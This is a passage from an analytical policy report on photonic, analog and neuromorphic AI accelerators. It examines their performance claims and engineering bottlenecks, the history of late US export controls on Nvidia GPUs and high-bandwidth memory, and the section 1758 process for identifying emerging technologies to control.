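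Researchers have reported higher speeds on narrower tasks. *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) describes a chip four times as fast as Lightmatter's. Its makers tested it on recognizing handwritten digits and detecting network attacks. Techdatorom's *Chinese researchers develop optical AI chip outperforming Nvidia A100* (2025) reports a speed of 35,700 trillion operations per second for LightGen, an image-generating chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities. Like the ACCEL vision chip's speed, this figure probably counts the passage of light as arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to what the chip could do with a language model.

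The German company Q.ANT already has processors in working computer centres. In March 2026 it installed its second generation at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) reported 50 times the throughput and a sixth of the energy use of the first generation, although the trade magazine Electro Optics presented these as gains over conventional electronics.

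The company's absolute figures are far less impressive. *Exploring Early AI Applications on Q.ANT's photonic Native Processing Servers* (Bacher, 2026) reports that one processor takes 0.6 seconds to classify an image with ResNet-18. The network needs about 1.8 billion multiply-accumulate steps per image, so the processor performs 3 billion a second. The A100's peak is 312 trillion. GPUs rarely reach their peak, but that hardly matters when the gap is a factor of 100,000. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) started up its own Q.ANT system in August 2026, and researchers there are still looking for applications that suit it, according to KIT's *Turbo Computing with Light Saves Time and Energy* (2026).

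Lumai, a British company, has made the strongest claim about large models. Its *A first for optical compute* (2026) announced that the company's Iris Nova server could run versions of the language model Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time. If optics did most of the arithmetic, this is a much bigger advance than anything in the Nature papers. But such servers also contain digital processors, which could run Llama without any optics. The result therefore means little without figures for the optical share of the work and for the whole server's speed and power use. Live in the Future, a technology website, listed the server's peak speed as undisclosed.

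### Analog and neuromorphic machines

Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids most conversions between analog and digital. Light from 16 tiny lamps passes through a liquid-crystal panel that holds the weights, and analog electronics do the remaining steps and feed the result back in. Each pass takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine repeats the loop until the values settle. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues used it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, fit simple curves and solve small optimisation problems (*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, 2025).

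The machine holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it works through them in 16 batches. In the smaller image test, a digital computer first reduced each picture from 784 numbers to 16. That step took 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the optical part used. The researchers also trained the network on a digital computer.

They projected an efficiency of 500 trillion operations per second per watt for a machine with 100 million weights, against 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs. The projection assumes 25 optical modules that together use 800 watts. But with 4 million weights per module, 25 are enough only if each module can handle both positive and negative weights. The present machine uses separate panels for positive and negative weights, and the larger machine would need 50 modules if it did the same.

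A Peking University press report, *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), made even larger claims for a chip that solves matrix equations using resistive memory, whose cells store numbers as conductances. Solving a matrix equation means finding the unknown inputs that would produce a given output, which is harder than the multiplication a neural network mostly needs. Each memory cell has only eight levels, or 3 bits, so the researchers got a rough answer from one circuit, measured the remaining error with another, and repeated the process, gaining about 3 bits of precision per round. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports solving 16 × 16 problems to 24 bits this way.

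The factor of 1,000 is a projection for faster circuits and larger arrays, and it is relative to one core of an Nvidia H100, not the whole GPU. The H100 has up to 16,896 cores, so 1,000 times the throughput of one core is about 6 per cent of the throughput of the whole chip. Zuo and colleagues used a single core because a GPU's throughput grows in proportion to its number of cores, and many solvers could in principle also share a chip. They projected a gain of about 10 times over one core for a 128 × 128 matrix with circuits as fast as those they measured, and a gain of 3 to 5 times in energy efficiency. These estimates include the converters, but a personal computer ran the experiment. The results matter more for radio signals and scientific computing than for language models.

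Neuromorphic systems are much larger, at least by neuron count. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and uses up to 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, from 2025, has over 2 billion on 960 chips. Intel reported that Hala Point performs more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, about three times the best GPU figure that Kalinin and colleagues cite. But Intel tested it by feeding random noise to a network with about nine in ten connections removed, and seems to have counted the operations that the chips could skip. An ordinary language model has far fewer operations to skip.

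In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on Loihi 2. They estimated, in preliminary results, that it could run up to three times as fast as comparable models on a small Nvidia module for robots and other devices, using half the energy. That makes neuromorphic chips plausible rivals to GPUs in drones and sensors, which may matter to a military, but it doesn't show that they could replace GPUs in data centres.

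### What stands between a fast multiplier and a useful AI chip

The energy cost of converters depends on how often a chip can reuse its weights. Once the weights are in place, a 128 × 128 photonic array needs 128 conversions for its inputs and 128 for its outputs, and performs 16,384 multiply-accumulate steps. That is 64 steps per conversion, and a larger array would do better. But setting the weights takes a further 16,384 conversions. If the array processes only one list of inputs before it loads new weights, the total is:

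16,384 + 256 = 16,640 conversions

The chip then needs about one conversion per step, so using light saves very little. With 1,000 lists of inputs per load, it performs about 60 steps per conversion.

This is why photonic chips are better suited to prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the prompt, than to generating the answer. In prefill, the model can process all the tokens of a 1,000-token prompt together, so the chip can reuse the same weights for each one. The model generates its answer one token at a time, so the chip can reuse the weights as often only if it serves many users at once, as GPUs do.

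Existing arrays are so small that they would have to load new weights constantly. These are the loads that each machine would need for one pass through a model with 8 billion weights:

| Machine | Weights it holds at once | Loads per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's analog optical computer | 256 | 31 million |
| PACE | 4,096 | 2 million |
| PACE 2 | 16,384 | 488,000 |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65,536 | 122,000 |

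A photonic chip has to load its weights from ordinary memory, so it has the same bottleneck that limits GPUs. An analog in-memory chip avoids this bottleneck because it stores every weight where it is used, but it needs at least one cell per weight. At 3 bits per cell, an 8-bit weight takes three cells, so a model with 8 billion of these weights takes 24 billion cells. The larger of the two chips in the Peking experiment has about a million cells.

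Noise and drift make the analog hardware harder to build and to trust. Lightmatter had to stabilise each of its processor's roughly one million photonic elements because their behaviour changes with temperature. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the energy needed for photonic arithmetic rises at least exponentially with precision. Microsoft's machine settles on an answer in about 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers read it over 6.4 microseconds, about 36 times as long, to reduce noise. In resistive memory, writing a weight introduces an error, and *Transcending resistive memory noise constraints for high-precision analogue computing* describes how such errors build up in models that generate an output over many steps. Engineers can train a network to tolerate some noise, but they may have to do this for each model a customer wants to run.

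Language models are harder still to run on these chips because they rely on attention, which compares every token with the others. In an ordinary layer, the weights stay fixed and the chip can load them in advance, but both matrices in attention depend on the prompt. The design in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids the slow step of setting weights by feeding two changing lists of numbers into the same optical unit, but the chip must then convert both lists.

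Training is harder than running a finished model because it changes the weights after every step, often by tiny amounts. A memory cell with eight levels can't record a change of a thousandth of its range. Some kinds of memory also wear out or switch slowly, and Liu and colleagues list this as a limit of phase-change devices. The largest network in Bacher's training experiments on Q.ANT hardware had about 21,600 adjustable numbers. Even spiking models are usually trained on GPUs first. In 2025, the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, on ordinary Chinese GPUs.

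Live in the Future describes one partial exception, an optical unit that helped to train networks with more than a billion weights. The unit avoids having to change its own weights by sending error signals through a fixed random pattern, but GPUs still do most of the training.

Software could hold these chips back or suddenly improve them. Most AI programs are written for digital arithmetic that gives the same answer every time. Q.ANT lets programmers use PyTorch, a standard AI toolkit, but its software still supports mainly small models. In March 2026 the company reported that its second generation was 25 times faster than its first at running ResNet-18. Bacher's figures, with the latest software, imply that it is 137 times faster. If software accounts for much of the difference between the two figures, a test of such a chip could be out of date within months.

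### Light as a connection between ordinary chips

Light is much closer to mass use in AI for connecting GPUs than for replacing them. Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers divide each layer's matrix among several. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan 2026), a Lightmatter talk, explains that long prompts force this division even before memory runs out, because the arithmetic is too much for one chip. Each chip calculates part of the answer, and the chips must exchange and add their results before the next layer can start. Copper cables can carry data at the speeds this exchange needs for only a metre or two, while optical fibre can link whole rows of racks.

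Both companies whose work appeared in Nature have moved toward using light to connect chips. When Lightmatter introduced its photonic processor, it said that today "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips." Lightelligence sells a system that links GPUs with optical switches and lists a prototype that puts the optical parts in the same package as the processor. Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optics in 2025.

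Optical links do no arithmetic, so they add nothing to a chip's total processing performance. But they can weaken export controls on chips by letting buyers combine many slower ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 6,912 optical modules to connect 384 of its Ascend AI chips, which partly makes up for the lower speed of each chip. Governments would find these links hard to restrict because Chinese companies such as Innolight are among the world's largest makers of optical modules, and American data centres buy from them.

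### Who can make the chips

The West doesn't have a clear design lead that an export control could protect. The United States and China each have a leading photonic processor company, Germany has Q.ANT, and Britain has Lumai. Intel and Zhejiang University have built neuromorphic systems of similar size.

It also doesn't have much of a lead in the factories these chips need. Zuo and colleagues used a commercial 40-nanometre process, and PACE's control chip uses a 28-nanometre process, at which Chinese factories already make chips in large volumes. Lightmatter's 12-nanometre control chips are more demanding, but China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has offered a 14-nanometre process since 2019. The photonic parts have features large enough to make with older equipment.

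China is also building factories for photonic chips. In June 2025, CHIPX, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University institute in Wuxi, began production on a pilot line for thin-film lithium niobate, a material that carries light differently when a voltage is applied. The Berlin research institute MERICS, in *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, links this investment to Beijing's wish to get around restrictions on chipmaking equipment. MERICS describes the line as still a research facility, though with more capacity than similar ones in Europe. By August 2026, TuringQ, which took part in the project, had raised nearly 1 billion yuan that year, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

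CHIPX's pilot line can make 12,000 six-inch wafers a year with about 350 chips on each, according to The Quantum Insider's *China's New Photonic Quantum Chip Promises 1,000-Fold Gains for Complex Computing Tasks* (2025). That would be 4.2 million chips a year, but each is only about 50 square millimetres. A Lightmatter array is about seven times as large, at 14 by 24.96 millimetres (Physics World). If CHIPX made only arrays of that size, with no defects, it could produce at most 600,000 a year, enough for 150,000 processors like Lightmatter's. Together, these would be about as fast as 10,000 Nvidia H200s on 16-bit numbers. This is only a rough guide, because lithium niobate chips may turn out faster than Lightmatter's silicon ones, but it suggests that one pilot line wouldn't change China's total computing power much.

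Foreign availability is therefore already high for today's chips. If Western governments banned their export to China, Chinese buyers could turn to Lightelligence or a university, and would lose little because none of the products can yet replace a GPU. This could change if a competitive chip depended on something Chinese companies could not make, more likely a part around the photonic or analog array than the array itself.

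### Which inputs a control could reach

Lithium niobate wafers would be a poor choice for export controls. Lightmatter and Lightelligence build on silicon and don't need them, and the leading supplier of the thin-film type, NanoLN, is Chinese. A Western control would invite a Chinese one in return, which could hurt companies such as Q.ANT more than their Chinese rivals.

Lasers offer a little more leverage, since Western and Japanese companies make many of the best ones. But Chinese companies produce ordinary communication lasers in bulk, and photonic processors can often use similar ones. Since February 2025, China has also required licences to export indium phosphide, the material in many of these lasers.

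American companies dominate commercial software for designing chips, including photonic ones. The United States restricted sales of chip design software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, showing that officials can act quickly. A longer ban would slow Chinese designers, especially on control chips with billions of transistors. It would affect their work on the optical parts less, because researchers can design those with free programs such as Meep.

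Factory equipment is still a choke point for China. The Wuxi photonic line has more than 100 chipmaking machines from leading international suppliers, according to TrendForce. These machines need spare parts and servicing. But plants that make 28-nanometre digital chips use many of the same types of machine, so a control broad enough to stop the photonic line would also affect ordinary chipmaking. Chinese toolmakers are strongest in this older equipment.

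Packaging and memory look like more promising targets for export controls. Lightmatter stacked its control chips and photonic arrays vertically to keep the connections short, and Liu and colleagues expect further progress to depend on denser stacking. Only a few companies, including Besi of the Netherlands, make the most precise machines for bonding chips this way. A photonic processor for large models would also need fast memory to supply its weights, and the United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. These controls already limit China's GPU production, so governments could slow photonic competitors without predicting which design will win. The memory control would work less well against an in-memory chip.

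### Forecasts and the evidence that would settle them

Optimists expect photonic chips to benefit from getting larger. Doubling the number of inputs and outputs quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the conversions, as long as the chip reuses its weights. Lightmatter's engineers think one chip could hold a 512 × 512 array, with 16 times as many weights as each of their current arrays. The company also points out that AI models have moved from 32-bit numbers to as few as 4 bits, which removes much of the need for precision that has held back analog computing. Liu and colleagues conclude that the field is moving from laboratory prototypes to industrial use, though they work for Lightelligence and have an interest in that conclusion.

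The best argument for scepticism also comes from Lightmatter, which acknowledges that moving data in AI systems uses at least as much energy as arithmetic. If arithmetic accounts for half of a system's energy, a chip that used no energy for arithmetic would only halve the total. A hundredfold gain in the efficiency of multiplication could therefore make the whole system less than twice as efficient. GPUs are also improving. The A100 performs about 1.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, and Kalinin and colleagues give a figure of 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs five years later. A photonic company that spends five years turning a prototype into a product could lose most of a threefold advantage over GPUs in that time.

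The sceptics have the better case for the next few years, at least for training and for large data centres. Their argument is weaker against the kind of machine Microsoft hopes to build, which would move much less data because it would keep both its weights and its intermediate results in analog form. But Microsoft has not yet shown that the design works with more than a few thousand weights.

Convincing evidence that a photonic chip can compete with GPUs would be a server that runs an open model with tens of billions of weights, gives answers as good as a GPU's, and serves many users at a comparable speed and cost. The power measurement would have to include the lasers, converters, memory, cooling and host processors. Testers should also run the same model with the optical part switched off, to check whether the server's digital chips account for most of its performance. An in-memory chip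 would also have to stay accurate for months without anyone rewriting its weights. To count as a substitute for GPUs in training, a chip of any type would have to train a model with billions of weights from scratch, without GPUs doing most of the computation.

A Chinese company that can't get enough of Nvidia's best GPUs might buy a photonic chip that was slower and used more electricity, provided that Chinese factories could make it in large numbers on equipment they already have. For export control, the relevant comparison is therefore with the chips that China can buy or make for itself. A photonic chip could compete with those years before it was good enough to win customers in the United States.

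## What late control of GPUs cost

Governments could wait to control a photonic or analog chip until it competes with GPUs. The United States took roughly this approach with GPUs. Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's AI chips for years before the first limit on them in 2022. People who favour early controls often cite this delay, and it did do harm. But many of the chips China obtained arrived after the control, because officials left a gap in it and took a year to close it.

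### From the V100 to the limit of 4,800

Nvidia's V100, launched in May 2017, was the company's first chip with units designed for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. It performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 125 × 16 = 2,000. The A100 followed in May 2020 with a TPP of 4,992. BIS published a limit of 4,800 on 7 October 2022, just under 29 months after the A100's launch. The limit was 4 per cent below the A100's TPP.

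The government had acted six weeks earlier, in late August 2022, when it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. The requirement was meant to keep the chips out of military equipment. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales, and that AMD had received a similar order for its best AI chip. According to Converge Digest, the order also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The October rule kept both conditions and set the data-transfer limit at the A100's rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

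BIS could therefore base its limit on a product that buyers already wanted, but this also let Nvidia see exactly which figure to change.

### The A800 and the H800

Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the A100's arithmetic speed but slower links. eeNews Europe reported that a Chinese distributor's specification listed the link speed as 400 gigabytes per second. According to TechNode (2022), Nvidia said the chip had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022 and nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. The A800 was presumably ready so soon because the August order had already disclosed the conditions.

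The H800 was a bigger problem for the control. It was an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and its TPP of about 15,800 was more than three times the limit.

Slower links slow training by less than these figures suggest. Suppose that in each step of training, a group of A100s spends 90 milliseconds on arithmetic and 10 exchanging results. On A800s the exchange takes 15 milliseconds, so the step takes 105 instead of 100. The H800's link speed was cut by more, so the exchange would take 22.5 milliseconds instead of 10, and the step would take 12.5 per cent longer. Engineers can avoid some of this delay by having the chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next.

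In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that some chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, and it dropped the data-transfer condition. It had also learned that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using others in data centres abroad, so it extended the licence requirement to more countries. It asked cloud companies for advice on further rules, but BIS (2026) announced a rule aimed at remote access through third countries only three years later.

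Nvidia had publicly confirmed the A800 by early November 2022, and BIS took another eleven months to respond. It spent part of that time reviewing 43 public comments and revising its formula with technical advisers. The rule-making was careful, but Chinese companies could keep buying chips in the meantime.

### How many chips reached China

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales by model, so the research group Epoch AI estimates them by dividing Nvidia's revenue by likely prices. The last two rows of this table are sums of Epoch's quarterly estimates. An H100 equivalent is the arithmetic power of one H100.

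| Period | Model | Estimated sales to China | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2022 | A100 | up to 147,000 | up to 46,000 |
| October 2022 to December 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| 2024 | H20 | 963,000 | 144,000 |

The A100 figure is the roughest. It assumes that China took a quarter of Epoch's worldwide total, because Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia had said China provided as much as a quarter of its data-centre revenue. It also leaves out A100s sold in 2020 and 2021. For the A800 and H800, the low ends of Epoch's quarterly ranges add up to 187,000 chips and the high ends to 302,000. The true total is probably nearer the middle, but the quarterly estimates could all be too high or all too low because they depend on similar price assumptions.

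Epoch counts about 7,000 H800s sold by the end of March 2023. If BIS had closed the gap then, Chinese buyers would not have received the other 109,000. The delay therefore mattered much less in the first five months after the A800 became public than in the next six.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was on sale from February 2024 until the US government restricted it in April 2025. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400. H100 equivalents understate the H20's usefulness because they measure only arithmetic speed. The H20 is well suited to generating text because it reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100.

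The A800s and H800s are now a small part of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two chips would make up 3 to 9 per cent of that total. They mattered more in 2023, when China had fewer alternatives.

The Chinese company DeepSeek needed only a small share of them. It trained DeepSeek-V3, the basis of its R1 reasoning model, on 2,048 H800s in about eight weeks. That number is less than 2 per cent of the H800s in Epoch's estimate, but it excludes the chips DeepSeek used for earlier experiments. Allen and Goldston cite a report that DeepSeek trained a model released in May 2024 on A100s stockpiled before the controls. DeepSeek's paper on that model, DeepSeek-V2, describes a cluster of H800s instead,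 so the company may have used the A100s mainly for other work.

Blocking exports of the H800 might not have prevented DeepSeek from training V3. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, reportedly owned about 10,000 A100s. At peak speeds, these could have done the arithmetic for V3's training in five to eleven weeks, depending on how much of it used the 8-bit format that the A100 lacks. Slower links would have made the training take longer. To prevent it, the United States would probably have had to restrict the A100 before High-Flyer bought its chips.

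### High-bandwidth memory

Officials had less excuse for their delay in controlling high-bandwidth memory. This is ordinary working memory stacked in layers and placed beside the processor, with thousands of short connections linking the two. Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs had used it since 2016, and Huawei's Ascend AI chips needed it too. But BIS did not restrict high-bandwidth memory when it restricted AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It did so on 2 December 2024, almost 26 months later.

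BIS told companies wanting more warning of new rules that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. Those buyers had much longer than six months to stockpile memory. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory because they expected export controls on it.

The consultancy SemiAnalysis later estimated China's stockpile at about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight each. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips of all types in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Tom's Hardware reported. At that rate, the stockpile could supply Huawei for about two years if the estimate is right. But outsiders can't check the estimate, and some of the memory was of older types.

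The entry would have been easy to write earlier. It covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack's area. The same wording would have covered the first generation, from 2015, which offered 128 gigabytes per second from about 40 square millimetres, or 3.2 per square millimetre. The entry also exempts memory already packaged with a processor, so Chinese buyers could still get 96 gigabytes of it in every H20 for another four months.

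### What an official could have known

In 2012, the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after its developers trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards. Each card would score about 50 on the measure the US later used, roughly a hundredth of the 2022 limit. Controlling such cards would have meant restricting a mass-market product because of one research result. An official worried about GPUs would probably have been thinking of supercomputers, since China's Tianhe-1A had become the world's fastest in 2010 with the help of 7,168 Nvidia chips. The existing measure for computers, adjusted peak performance, already addressed that concern.

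By 2017 there were clearer signs that AI chips would matter. Nvidia was designing chips for AI, Google's AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players, and in July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. But even the present US limits would not cover Nvidia's V100. Its TPP of 2,000 is below 2,400, and its performance density, at 815 square millimetres, is about 2.5, below the 3.2 required at that score. To cover it, the limit would have had to be about 2,000, close to the score of the best chip then on sale. Within three and a half years, Nvidia was selling a gaming card, the RTX 3090, with a score of about 2,270, so the limit would soon have needed raising, as the old limits for digital computers did.

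A control on Nvidia alone could also have sent its Chinese customers to Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910, released in 2019, had a TPP of about 4,100, twice the V100's. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had the world's best factories, made the chip, and the United States did not begin to cut Huawei off from TSMC until May 2020.

The case for acting in 2020 is much stronger. In January, OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably with more computing power. In May, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was far larger than its predecessors and was trained on V100s. Nvidia launched the A100 the same month. The US government had already restricted exports to several Chinese AI companies over the surveillance of Uyghurs, and it was learning to use its powers over foreign chip factories. It could have defended a limit on the A100 that year with public evidence.

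Controlling GPUs in 2020 would still have been a bold decision. Few people outside the field thought then that a program for writing text had much to do with national security, and even the 2022 rule came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT. Officials are in some ways better placed to control photonic and analog chips now than they were to control GPUs in 2020, because they know how much computing power matters to AI. But they have no product like the A100 on which to base a limit.

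### Nvidia's research budget

Companies told BIS that revenue from China helps pay for American research. Nvidia's accounts can be used to estimate roughly what an earlier control might have cost if it had removed a quarter of data-centre sales.

| Financial year ending | Data-centre sales | A quarter of these | Research spending | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | $1.9 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.0 billion |
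| January 2021 | $6.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.9 billion | $4.3 billion |
| January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $11.9 billion | $8.7 billion | $29.8 billion |

If Nvidia had lost $1.7 billion of sales in the year to January 2021, its profit would have fallen by about $1 billion, because it would not have had to pay to make the chips. The company could have absorbed that without cutting research, though its managers might have chosen to cut it anyway. A control that also covered gaming cards would have been more serious. According to TechNode, China provided 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2022 financial year. That was about $7 billion, more than Nvidia spent on research.

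When the control did come, a worldwide shortage of AI chips protected Nvidia. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* records that China fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data-centre revenue in the quarter after the 2023 rule, but total data-centre revenue grew by 217 per cent over the year. Other customers were waiting to buy the chips that China couldn't. That would not have been the case in 2017, and probably not in 2020. Makers of photonic chips have no such queue of customers today, and a start-up with few customers could lose its largest market before it had another.

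### Whether China would have started sooner

China's supercomputers are the nearest thing to a test of earlier control. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. In June 2016 China's Sunway TaihuLight became the world's fastest computer, using processors designed in China. The ban removed a reason to keep buying from Intel, though work on that family of chips had begun long before it.

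Commercial buyers behaved differently. Nvidia claimed 95 per cent of China's AI chip market before the sanctions, although the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon were already selling alternatives. In IDC's 2025 figures, Nvidia's share was 55 per cent. The controls evidently led customers to accept local chips they could have bought before, much as Huber described in quantum laboratories. Earlier controls would probably have led them to switch sooner.

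It is less clear how quickly Chinese companies could have replaced Nvidia, because even the number of chips they made in 2024 is uncertain. One Epoch AI article cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year, while roughly a million Nvidia GPUs were legally delivered to China. Epoch's later dataset lists about 400,000 910Bs, plus 50,000 of the newer 910C. Those chips would have had more total arithmetic power than all the H20s sold in China that year (180,000 H100 equivalents against 144,000). But Chinese factories alone could not have made that many. Many of Huawei's chips contained silicon that TSMC had made for an intermediary, apparently without knowing that it was for Huawei.

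BIS was counting on this weakness. When a company complained that the 2022 rule had helped Chinese suppliers, BIS replied that it had aimed the list controls at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make. That reply is reasonable for GPUs, because restrictions on advanced factories limited how fast Huawei could replace Nvidia. It would be much weaker for photonic and analog chips, most of which Chinese factories can already make.

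### The partial relaxation of 2026

In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for the H200. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would allow just under a million of these chips into China, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The think tank IFP describes one argument for such sales, which is that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips and deny customers to Huawei. If that worked, a government could correct an overly strict control by relaxing it later.

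Beijing had already banned purchases of the H20, and it reportedly made some approvals conditional on also buying Chinese chips. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

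Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $22,000 to $30,000 for chips of this generation, those sales come to 80,000 to 109,000 chips, about a tenth of what the policy allowed.

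Opponents of early control can point out that the restrictions gave Beijing its reason to distrust American supply. Supporters can reply that China had wanted its own chips long before 2022 and would have used unlimited GPUs to train better models in the meantime. Supporters have the stronger argument for the A100 and H800, which Chinese companies did use to train better models. But the failure of the H200 policy suggests that a government may not be able to list a chip early and simply reverse the decision if it proves wrong, because the target country may have its own industry to protect by the time the control is relaxed.

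## How the US government searches for technologies to control

A government that can't easily reverse an early listing needs a reliable way to decide what to list. The United States relies on the search that section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act requires. By late 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited this search with 47 controls, one of which had expired. More than half cover toxins and ingredients for chemical weapons, and none covers an AI chip or a quantum computer.

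### What section 1758 requires

The law requires the president to run a permanent process with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It doesn't define "emerging" or "foundational", as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* points out. Officials draw on public information, intelligence, reviews of foreign investments and outside advisers. They look only for technologies that the main existing controls don't cover, so an optical computer that met the old definition in entry 4A004 would fall outside the search. Most photonic accelerators probably don't meet that definition.

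The U.S. Code lists three factors that officials must consider: how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. The law assigns the factors no weights, and a technology doesn't have to satisfy all three to be controlled. All three would weigh against controlling today's photonic chips, because Chinese companies already make them and American start-ups would lose customers they need.

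The process must include a period for public comment. Commerce then sets the control, either by publishing a rule or by telling individual companies that they need a licence, as it told Nvidia in August 2022. It must at least require a licence for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to MassPoint's *Commerce Department Opens Process to Identify "Emerging Technologies" for Export Control* (2018). But Commerce doesn't have to require one when a company sells a finished product that it generally offers to customers, along with the know-how that comes with it. Officials are therefore under more legal pressure to stop a joint venture from passing on a chip design than to stop sales of the chip itself, though BIS can still restrict the chip.

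The State Department must also propose each technology to the relevant international regime. If the regime hasn't added it after three years, officials may decide whether national security justifies keeping the American control. This rule is weaker than a sunset clause because the control continues if nobody decides.

Listing a technology can affect investment as well as exports. Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018) notes that foreign investors may have to notify the government before putting money into a company that develops a listed technology. This requirement could matter more than the export licence to a photonic chip start-up with few sales.

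### The fourteen categories of 2018

BIS began its public search on 19 November 2018 with a notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). Companies had expected a draft list of specific technologies, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. They got 14 broad categories, largely the same as those in a Defense Department report on China from earlier that year:

- biotechnology
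- artificial intelligence
- positioning, navigation and timing
- microprocessors
- advanced computing
- data analytics
- quantum information and sensing
- logistics
- 3D printing
- robotics
- brain-computer interfaces
- hypersonics
- advanced materials
- advanced surveillance

Most categories came with examples, and four of these named hardware that the United States later controlled, at least in part.

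| Example in the 2018 notice | First closely related US control | Time since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| AI chipsets | AI chips, October 2022 | 3 years 11 months |
| Memory-centric logic | In-memory chips, October 2022 (analog ones only until November 2023) | 3 years 11 months |
| Quantum computing | Quantum computers, September 2024 | 5 years 10 months |
| Stacked memory on chip | High-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | 6 years |

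Judging BIS by these delays is a little unfair, because a phrase like "AI chipsets" is much less specific than a threshold, and Nvidia didn't launch the A100 until 2020. But this doesn't excuse the delay for stacked memory, which Nvidia was already using in 2018. The notice did not mention photonic or neuromorphic chips, though its examples of neural networks included "brain modelling".

Many of the comments to BIS objected that the categories were too broad. Computer vision and speech recognition, for example, are whole fields with mostly civilian uses, and researchers in many countries publish work on them. Chip companies warned that if only the United States imposed controls, customers would switch to foreign competitors. Universities wanted to protect basic research, although BIS had said in the notice that it didn't want to extend its authority over such research. All of these groups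 had an interest in fewer controls, but their complaint about breadth was fair. BIS had no definition of an emerging technology, so it had asked them how to define one.

BIS asked similar questions about "foundational" technologies in August 2020. It later stopped trying to separate the two groups and called them all "Section 1758 technologies".

### Where the 47 controls came from

The page for BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*, the office that runs the search, lists one control that the United States imposed alone and 46 that it adopted through international regimes. Of the 46, 31 came through the Australia Group, which coordinates controls related to chemical and biological weapons. These include controls on 24 precursor chemicals and four marine toxins. The other 15 came through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Seven of those are in the electronics category and cover items such as microwave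 transistors, methods of polishing silicon wafers and materials for power electronics, but none covers a type of AI processor.

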